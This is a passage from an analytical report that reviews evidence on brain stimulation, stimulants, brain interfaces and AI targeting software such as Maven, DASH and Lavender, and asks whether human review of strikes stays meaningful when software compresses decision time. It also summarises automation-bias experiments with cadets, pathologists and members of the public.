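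The clearest gains were in noticing that a light or dial had changed and in keeping the tanks level. "Targeting", which in this test means holding the cursor in its circle, barely improved, and the difference was not statistically significant at higher loads. If the effect is real, it probably helps people notice things sooner. But the trial did not time perception separately from the other stages, and nobody in it had to judge anything resembling an attack.

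Later work has not shown a dependable gain. *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance* (van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used soldiers or military tasks. Several of the reviewers work for defence laboratories in Australia, Britain and the United States. They found some promise for multitasking and visual search but no reliable effect on vigilance, meaning sustained attention to rare signals. An earlier review was more positive, finding some benefit in 26 of 34 studies.

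In *Military applications of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) for enhanced multitasking performance*, Nadler, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found 35 studies of multitasking, only two of them military. Both came from Nelson's team and used the same set of tasks. Nadler and colleagues remain interested in the technique but consider the evidence too weak to recommend its widespread use in training or operations.

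Some of the studies reviewed contradict each other. One team stimulated the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, at 1.5 milliamps and found that people switched more easily back to a task they had just left. Another team applied the same current to the same place and found that switching became harder when the order of tasks was predictable. In a third study, people monitored and identified contacts in a naval game. Players who were already good at the game did not improve under any kind of stimulation, and some of the weaker ones made more mistakes.

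Results on vigilance are no more consistent. Nelson and McKinley's laboratory had earlier reported that stimulation kept sleep-deprived volunteers alert better than caffeine did, and for three times as long. But *Combined and Isolated Effects of Acute Exercise and Brain Stimulation* found no effect on sustained attention in healthy young adults. In *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation*, stimulation measurably changed the brain's electrical activity but did not significantly improve performance on a long, dull task. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a change in a brain recording as a change in what the person can do.

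Santander, Leslie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects*, searched 721 results from 106 reports for settings that might make the technique reliable. They compared factors including the strength, duration and timing of the current and the number of electrodes, and almost none consistently predicted a benefit. In the model that combined all the reports, the settings and experimental design together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in results.

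The quality of the underlying studies is also a problem. *Meta-analysis of variance in tDCS effects on response inhibition* covered 53 studies of people's ability to hold back a response, as a soldier must when a target turns out to be a child. Most had small samples, and only five had registered their plans in advance. Small, unregistered studies tend to exaggerate effects because positive results are more likely to be published.

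Alternating current, a different technique, may do better. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* reports benefits from it. So brain stimulation may yet help some people with some tasks, but an air force could not plan around it today.

Stimulant drugs have a longer record, mainly as a remedy for tiredness. The US Air Force has given crews on long missions dextroamphetamine and, more recently, modafinil. Sleep loss slows reactions and makes people miss some signals altogether, and these drugs reduce both effects. They therefore help tired people perceive signals faster and keep their judgment from slowing as the night goes on. They do much less for people who have slept, and may not make them faster at all. In 2017, Franke and colleagues published a double-blind trial with 39 chess players. Players on modafinil or methylphenidate took longer over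 their games and ran out of time more often.

### Flagging images from brain signals

An analyst searching satellite photographs must look at each one, judge it and mark it. In the 2000s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, ran a programme to let analysts skip the marking. When a person spots something he is looking for, his brain produces a characteristic electrical response about a third of a second later, often before he could press a button. Electrodes on the scalp can detect this response.

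Gerson, Parra and Sajda, at Columbia University, published an early demonstration in 2006. Five people watched sequences of 2,500 images at about ten a second, too fast to mark any by hand, while a cap with 59 sensors recorded their brain activity. Software then re-sorted the images by the strength of the response. On average, 92% of the images that contained a target ended up among the first 250. Viewing a full sequence took just over four minutes, and the viewer could then study those 250 images at leisure.

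DARPA later combined the method with a wide-angle camera meant to warn soldiers of approaching threats. It reported in 2012 that, in field tests, the camera and its software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour. When a person in a sensor cap viewed the detections, that number fell to five, and the system recognised 91% of the targets.

These are among the best results for any brain interface used by healthy people. The method removes acting almost entirely and reduces judging to a flash of recognition, "that looks like something". This is enough to decide which photographs deserve a proper look, so an analyst may have more time to deliberate over the ones that matter. But an analyst who recognises a lorry this way still doesn't know who is in it or whether it should be bombed, so recognition is not enough to decide on an attack.

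### Implants and wearable devices

The skull blurs brain signals, so implants pick them up more clearly than external sensors do, but implants require surgery. In the trials that had reported results by 2025, most users had paralysis or severe speech loss, and for them an implant can restore a lost ability. A healthy pilot can already use his hands and voice, so an implant would have to outperform those to be useful to him.

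On the published figures, brain implants are not yet faster than the hand or the voice. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first volunteer had reached 8 bits per second in a test of cursor control, while its own engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The same year, a team at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text at roughly 32 words a minute, with about 97% of the words correct. By Zheng and Meister's arithmetic for typing, that is under 3 bits per second. A lecturer speaks at about 160 words a minute. Other implants have been faster but less accurate, and later ones may well be faster than the hand. They would then shorten the time it takes to act on a decision, by a few tenths of a second for pressing a button and by rather more for giving a spoken order.

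Speeding up decisions further raises the problem of which brain signals count as a decision. Jiang points out that a word can be active in the brain while it is only one of several the person might say, and that people prepare actions and then cancel them. In 2016 researchers in Berlin found that people could cancel a movement until about a fifth of a second before it began. An interface that fired a weapon as soon as it detected preparation would save time by removing the operator's last chance to cancel.

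Designers can have the user confirm what the device has decoded, but this takes time, and Jiang expects confirmation to account for more of the limit on speed as decoding improves. In a 2025 study of four people with implants, Kunz and colleagues at Stanford used software that could decode sentences the users only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The software sometimes also picked up inner speech that nobody had asked the users to produce. One of their remedies was a password that the user had to think of before decoding began.

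Wearable devices don't require surgery, but most are slower. In 2025 Meta published results for a wristband that reads the electrical activity of muscles, making it an alternative to a brain-computer interface. People wrote about 21 words a minute with it by moving a finger as if holding a pen.

Recent progress with sensor caps comes partly from adding AI. In a 2025 study at the University of California, Los Angeles, software used the screen image to predict which target the user was steering towards. With its help, a paralysed participant hit targets nearly four times as fast, but some of this gain in the speed of acting came from the software's prediction of what the person wanted. A wrong prediction is harmless when the target is a dot on a screen, but if the dots were aircraft, the software would be taking over part of the operator's decision.

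### What armed forces hope to gain

Armed forces are investing anyway. Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025), in *Augmentation Nation*, describe American, Chinese and Russian programmes that range from alertness drugs to neural implants. In their account, the United States leads in the underlying science but has no single strategy, China moves discoveries quickly from civilian laboratories to its armed forces, and Russia concentrates on drugs and cognitive methods. They urge Washington to hurry, arguing that "delay is decline". However, ambition and spending don't show that any country's soldiers decide faster. Researchers who could test this are still struggling with basic questions of method, which take up much of NATO's *Neuroenhancement in Military Personnel* (2024).

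DARPA's most direct attempt at an interface for healthy soldiers is its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, which began in 2018. Its goal was to read from and write to the brain without surgery, with a delay of no more than 50 milliseconds. That would be quick enough to steer a drone. But an officer with 51 seconds to judge a missile would save only about half of one per cent of that time if the delay were 50 milliseconds instead of 300.

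*Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, 2020) describes a game held in July 2018 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to explore what soldiers might do with such devices. Technical and military experts applied a "toolbox" of imagined future interfaces to two urban combat scenarios. They expected the devices to speed up communication, give a unit a better shared picture of events and let one person control several machines. They thought direct communication between brains would change operations most and also carry the greatest risks.

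The game is useful evidence of what experienced people would want, but it measured nothing, since the devices existed only on paper. The players noted that everything would depend on how faithfully and reliably real devices worked in combat. Binnendijk and colleagues add that the interfaces could create new points of failure and give an enemy a way to reach their wearers, and that infantry soldiers in particular might not trust the technology.

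Most of the benefits the players expected were in perceiving and acting. A shared picture could also help people judge, if it gave them better evidence and not just more. Controlling several machines could easily make judging harder. If an operator has a minute to judge what one drone has found, and then takes on five more because his interface makes them easy to steer, he has ten seconds for each.

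## What happens to human review when software speeds up targeting?

A decision-support system can save an officer far more time than an implant could, because it does much of the work that comes before the decision. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the armed forces use to find targets and plan attacks. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI into its work. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

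### How Maven shortens the kill chain

Before Maven, staff gathered evidence from systems that didn't share data, sometimes using printouts from different terminals. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's first director, recalls that people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that targeting used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved each detection between them by hand.

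Maven brings this material together on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The table shows how a target moves through the kill chain.

| Step | What the software does | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Draws a yellow box around a possible target in drone or satellite images | Whether the label is right |
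| Fix | Shows images, radar, intercepted signals and documents together | What the object is, and whether the evidence is current |
| Track | Updates the shared map | Whether it is still the same object, and who is near it |
| Target | Ranks available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Whether to attack at all, given the likely harm to civilians |
| Engage | Passes on the order | Whether to call off the attack |
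| Assess | Collects images and reports of the damage | Whether the attack worked, and whom it hurt |

Since late 2024 Maven has also included a language model from the AI company Anthropic, which the Pentagon has now barred and is replacing. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask for, say, a list of radar stations ranked by importance. After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

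Nearly all the time saved comes from the tasks in the middle column. The tasks in the right-hand column take a reviewer about as long as before, unless better-organised evidence helps or the reviewer does them less thoroughly.

### A thousand decisions an hour

The 18th Airborne Corps, an American formation that deploys at short notice, developed Maven's targeting tools in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which range from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American military history.

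Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, where a decision means choosing a target or dismissing it. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people share the work equally, each person has 72 seconds per decision. With 2,000 people, each would have two hours.

These figures are upper bounds, because not everyone in a targeting cell reviews targets. If five of the 20 do, they have 18 seconds of one person's time for each decision, or nine seconds each if two of them must approve it. Some decisions take less time than others. Suppose the five reviewers dismiss 900 of the 1,000 candidates in ten seconds each, because the yellow box plainly contains a civilian object such as a tractor. That leaves 90 seconds for each of the other 100. In that time, a reviewer could read a 200-word summary and think about it for 40 seconds, but couldn't make many enquiries about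 who is inside a building.

The 2,000 presumably spent much of their time collecting and passing on data, so an army could do without most of them and lose little judgment. It would lose some chances to catch mistakes, though, since someone copying a report by hand may notice that it is five years old.

The 1,000 decisions are a goal, and the exercises did not show that anyone had reached it. Vision of Humanity says that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, "seemingly confirmed" that his forces had reached the goal in Iran. But Cooper said only that AI could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, a claim about individual tasks.

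### The case that software buys time to think

Cooper also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". On this view, software does the clerical work and leaves people more time for judgment. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. Where analysts are that scarce, some information would go unexamined without software.

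Cukor's percentages show how much time software could save. Suppose an analyst spends an hour on each target, 58 minutes collecting data and two analysing it. If software cuts the collecting to one minute, he can spend 59 minutes on analysis, or he can keep to two minutes and get through 20 targets an hour. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That is true in both cases, but in the second the analyst handles 20 times as many targets and gives each no more thought than before.

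The US Air Force tested planning software in 2025 in three trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first, the Air Force said, software made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. In the second, crews and software matched aircraft and weapons to targets. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that not all the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather.

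The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favourable account, in which the software was about as accurate as people. It reports that 70% of the recommendations were valid in one case, and that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. The developers had only two weeks to write the software, so its error rate is a poor guide to what a finished product could do.

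Subtle errors take time to find, however. Suppose a commander needs two minutes to check a plan. His staff takes 16 minutes to produce three plans and he takes six to check them, for a total of 22 minutes. The software produces ten plans in eight seconds and he takes 20 minutes to check them, so he has more to choose from but finishes only about two minutes sooner. He could save much more time by checking only three of the ten, but then he would depend on whatever picked those three.

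The software did much better in the third trial, in September 2025. It produced a plan in less than a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the people's.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most participants knew air operations, but the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled ship, and put them under stress. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing material and often forgot or misremembered it, whereas the company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it for its software. Drafting such plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that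 a unit can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for real operations.

The trial is good evidence that software can draft plans quickly and well, but weaker evidence about review, because the figures measure the plans and not how well anyone checked them. Participants who wrote a viable plan only half the time may have lacked the knowledge to spot the three machine plans in 100 that would fail. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one, so they may have spotted them anyway, but a trial would have to test this separately.

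### Where the saved time goes

In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Ohlund said afterwards that the software's output would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously". A Canadian participant in the third trial hoped instead that AI would free up time for "the human aspects of warfare".

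Some researchers call the shrinking of planning time "decision compression", and fear that commanders and military lawyers will end up merely approving what the software proposes. Craig Jones, who studies those lawyers at Newcastle University, said that AI recommends targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought" (Fortune, 2026). Planning time was shrinking long before AI. Jones and Kinsella (2026) write in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* that in the Second World War, going from aerial photographs to a finished target file could take months. Armed drones later removed most of the delay between seeing a target and firing at it.

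How commanders measure success affects how they use the time that software saves. The general who championed Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps assessed it by targeting efficiency, and the Army sets its goal in decisions per hour. An officer who spends an extra ten minutes checking a doubtful building gets no credit under either measure. Jones and Kinsella also quote the phrase "speed wins" from the Pentagon's AI strategy.

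Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) support the software, and in *Beyond Targeting* they recommend using it to plan air operations and supply ammunition as well. But they warn that leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time hard judgments still need, because AI does not speed up every step equally. They also worry that officers will cross-check less if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything".

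Hill and Gerras (2026), whose War Room article presented people as slowing machine-speed kill chains, expect some overloaded reviewers to bundle many recommendations into one approval and others to accept whatever the machine recommends. Still others may change the machine's settings without permission, so that it shows them shorter summaries or handles more cases by itself. Each of these workarounds keeps the queue moving and leaves a human approval on record. Hill and Gerras take this as a reason to give machines more authority, but it is an equally good reason to send reviewers fewer targets when the enemy isn't setting the deadline.

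Israel's experience suggests how long the queue of targets awaiting review can become. Its former military chief of staff said that one AI system, apparently the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, could generate around 100 targets a day. The army had previously produced about 50 a year, as Tech Brew recounts. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the critics Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who conclude that the purpose of such systems is "target expansion, not refinement". The figures support the claim of expansion but don't rule out refinement. An army could in principle examine a long list carefully, but it would need many more reviewers.

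### The triage trap

Extra time for review helps only with the targets that a person gets to see. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes workflows in which software determines which options reach a commander. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the commander sees only that one. He can think about it for an hour and never learn that the software had rejected a better target or another explanation of the same image.

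By the working test, such a commander has the time and authority but lacks some of the relevant facts, and may have no way of knowing that he lacks them.

Talbert saw something similar in a training exercise in which he played for the enemy side. His team was using AI to search a hotel's camera footage for a member of the other team, who slipped out of a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise. The software ranked that camera's footage below footage with likelier matches. Another sensor then suggested that the man had left, so an analyst rewound the video and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the mistake because he had a second source of information and access to the footage that the software had ranked low.

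Commanders have always depended on other people to filter information, and the 2,000 staff of 2003 must have discarded a great deal too. Talbert agrees that the pressures are old but argues that AI intensifies them. One difference is that a commander can ask analysts what they left out and why, whereas a small cell may not know what its software left out.

Human review also depends on how well the software filters what reviewers see, because they can correct a wrong label only if the software shows them the object. According to Tech Brew, as of 2024 Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in American military tests, compared with about 84% for human analysts. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since the 2024 assessment of the 18th Airborne Corps.

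On the other hand, nobody could choose a target from footage that Votel's analysts never had time to watch. Maven may therefore reveal more possible targets overall while narrowing the choice in a particular attack. Talbert wants military doctrine to require systems to show alternative targets and competing explanations, even if that slows them somewhat. He would relax such rules for missile defence.

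### Twenty seconds for each target

The most disputed evidence about hurried review comes from Gaza. Lavender, another Israeli system, reportedly gave almost everyone there a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing (The Washington Times, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the accounts, the officers said that Lavender's list had held as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. Reviewers reportedly checked little more than whether the target was a man.

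If this account is accurate, the reviewers were only approving the software's choices. One officer said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". With 37,000 names, a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed, and checking each person's sex would catch only the women among them.

The Israeli army disputed the report the same day. A spokesman said that Lavender was a database that helps analysts, not a list of targets to attack. He added that analysts must examine each target independently, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve it, according to UPI (2024). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published some months later by the British think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless the army opens its systems to them, but argues that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed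 over accuracy. The 20-second figure therefore still rests on the officers' testimony, which the army counters with an account of its rules.

Both accounts could be true, since the army described what reviewers are supposed to do and the officers described what they did. The 20-second check may also have been one of several. That would be reassuring if another reviewer took longer, but not if each reviewer assumed that someone else had checked carefully.

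The officer quoted by UPI said that he handled dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 36 targets would take 12 minutes. If he had no other duties, he could have spent 13 minutes on each in an eight-hour day, so the software's speed cannot fully explain why the reviews were so short. According to the officers, reviewers spent only seconds on most people on the long list because they were of such low importance, though someone had apparently still judged them worth bombing.

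### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used AI on a much larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS estimates is ten times as many as would have been possible before. Stanley stated in a sworn declaration that they had used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all the American strikes.

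This comes to one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the 38 days. Even the first day's rate, about 42 an hour, is far below the Army's goal, although that goal also counts targets that reviewers dismiss. The rate of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, because staff may have examined some weeks before the war. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official, said the time for review was "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Critics often cite the bombing of a school in Minab on the first day, though AI's role in it is unclear.

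Speed had benefits in this campaign. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that an American general credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That helps a crew avoid an Iranian missile without taking time away from anyone's decision to attack. Quick strikes on air defences and launchers could also protect American forces. But the White House's total also included 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base, and commanders could probably have set a later deadline for most of them.

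By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets, yet the fighting continued into November. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. If the list was nearly exhausted that early, Cooper's forces could probably have spent longer on some of the targets.

If commanders had used the saved time to decide more carefully, one might expect fewer civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. But that software was older, and the number of deaths also depends on where and how often an air force attacks. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. An American strike in Iraq in February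 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and an official said at the time that the strikes had used AI. A military spokesperson later told Airwars and The Independent that the armed forces had "no way of knowing" whether they had used it in specific strikes. Without such records, they can't compare how long people spent reviewing targets, or how often they rejected them, with and without the software.

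## Do people check a machine's advice or ratify it when time is short?

Most of the evidence on how carefully people check a machine's recommendations comes from experiments, because there are so few records from real operations. An experimenter can make some of the advice wrong on purpose and count how many people follow it.

### Two kinds of error

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission if the software labels a bus "missile launcher" and he approves the label. He makes an error of omission if the software marks a real launcher but not the ambulance beside it, and he never notices the ambulance. To measure omissions, a researcher has to know how many ambulances people would have missed without the software.

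Errors of commission need a similar comparison, since someone who approves a wrong label might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers therefore often have participants answer, see the advice and answer again. If a participant changes a correct answer to match wrong advice, the advice almost certainly caused the error. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, where a person rejects correct advice from a machine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls these two failures over-reliance and under-reliance. Counting how often people agree with a machine cannot distinguish either failure from sensible use, because agreeing with correct advice is not an error.

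When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the advice pulled it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a doctor first estimates 20%, the software says 40% and the doctor settles on 30%, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice from others, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026).

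The rate at which people follow wrong advice also depends on which cases are counted. Suppose an officer receives 100 recommendations, ten of which are wrong, and he follows five of those ten. He has missed half of the machine's mistakes, even though he followed wrong advice in only 5% of all cases.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Of the 529 cadets invited at West Point, the US Army's academy, 236 completed the survey in May 2025. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from a 2022 survey of nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education.

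Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They had five untimed practice rounds and then ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

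Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds. In the harder ones, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not always check the advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
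| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row comes from a regression limited to 870 rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. The advice was wrong in about half of all rounds, so leaving out the other rounds roughly doubles the rates of following wrong advice, from 9.0% to 18% and from 3.9% to 8%. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and participants' knowledge and opinions of AI, which makes little difference.

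Even these higher rates probably understate how often wrong advice led participants to abandon a right answer, because some were already wrong before they saw the advice. In the practice rounds, the public got 52% right, barely better than guessing, and the cadets got 77%. If each group's initial answers were as accurate in the easier rounds, wrong advice overturned about 35% of the public's right answers and 11% of the cadets'.

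The figure of 45% for rejecting right advice is less reliable. Four of the experiment's nine conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people with five easier rounds each should have produced about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 in the table. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the person had already answered correctly and the advice agreed, and to treat these as rejections because the person didn't change their answer. Otherwise both groups would have rejected right advice about nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. These figures probably can't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias.

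The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is more convincing. Cadets also changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the experimenters said the source of the advice had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when they said it was still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the cadets' results but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the survey three years after the public, by which time chatbots had become familiar. In the regression, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so if West Point's training helped, it may not have been by teaching cadets about AI.

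The experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds gave participants less time, hid more of the aircraft, and always came last. It also didn't measure omissions, because participants could revise an answer only after seeing advice.

### Advice that nobody could check

The public's figures come from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for people with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. They attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfident beginners, who know enough to trust AI but not enough to know its limits. However, these percentages include sensible changes of answer. Participants switched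 about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which could be because of the shorter time, the hidden features or both.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that a machine's advice had a much stronger influence. Their participants, 135 in a university laboratory and 423 online, played drone operators. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

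When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. Making the robot less humanlike had little effect. When a motionless machine displayed its advice in a text box, participants still reversed their identification 65% of the time.

Nobody rushed the participants, and the image stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted. But it no longer showed the symbol, so they could only search their memory and, like the imaginary pilot, had no evidence to examine. Following a more competent adviser can be reasonable when one's own memory is poor, and the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. However, they had no evidence for this rating, because the experiment never told them who had been right.

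People in the aircraft experiment could check the advice, at least in the easier rounds, and they followed wrong advice much less often. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that this was the reason. Still, Holbrook's results show that people can defer to a useless machine even without time pressure.

### What happens when researchers vary the time

Experiments on advice don't consistently show that people rely more on machines when time is short, though many researchers treat this as established. *Offloading Score* (2026), for example, proposes a new measure of reliance on AI and tests it by giving people either one hour or four to build a web application. The test depends on the assumption that a valid measure will show more reliance in the one-hour group.

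In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) summarises related work in which people with enough time tended to ignore a reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under pressure, they complied and did at least as well as the aid. The 2013 experiment found that complying under pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find.

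Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2022) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. In one version of the experiment, the advice came before people inspected the image, and time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid; in another, the advice came afterwards, and time pressure harmed only people who had no aid. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, also found that time pressure made people worse at the task even when they had an aid. Rosbach and colleagues cite the 2022 results as evidence that people rely less on advice under time pressure, while Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, emphasise that participants accepted many wrong recommendations.

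Salatino and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, in which people used automated advice to choose unmanned vehicles for missions. They caught fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. This is the clearest evidence here that haste weakens checking, because the experiment measured how often people caught wrong advice, not just how often they agreed with the machine.

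Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people, nearly all pathologists, to do a task from pathologists' regular work: estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. On average the AI made the estimates more accurate.

Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias as cases where wrong AI advice moved an estimate from the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a certain genetic test, to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. There were 19 such reversals under the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. The average error in these cases was larger under the countdown, at 28 percentage points compared with 19, but with so few cases and such a wide spread among them, that difference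 could be chance.

The pathologists relied more on the AI's advice under the countdown. On a version of the weight of advice that runs from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure counted for less than the pathologist's own without the countdown (0.41 against 0.57) and for almost as much with it (0.48 against 0.50). Pathologists with more years of experience relied on the AI less. The effects were moderate, and the pathologists still used their own judgment. But software that moves everyone's estimate slightly further in the same direction can change many decisions close to a threshold.

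Salatino's own experiment is closer to a decision to attack. It gave 36 Belgian military cadets and officers 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a drone strike, with or without an AI recommendation. In clear cases they nearly always chose correctly. When an attack would remove enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, they attacked 60% of the time. The researchers reported no significant effect of time or AI on these choices, though with 36 people they could have missed a modest one. They did not report how often participants followed wrong recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether haste led people to ratify the AI's advice without checking it.

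Participants felt less responsible with AI advice, rating their responsibility at 69 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 75 without it. The shorter deadline lowered the rating from 73 to 71. Feeling slightly less responsible is a bad sign in a system that relies on the operator to object, though it doesn't prove that someone thought less carefully.

Other military participants have said they distrust a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, several questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none described following its advice blindly. Their accounts may be accurate, but advice can influence people without their noticing, so their stated reasons are weaker evidence than what they do when the advice is wrong.

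### Why the results differ

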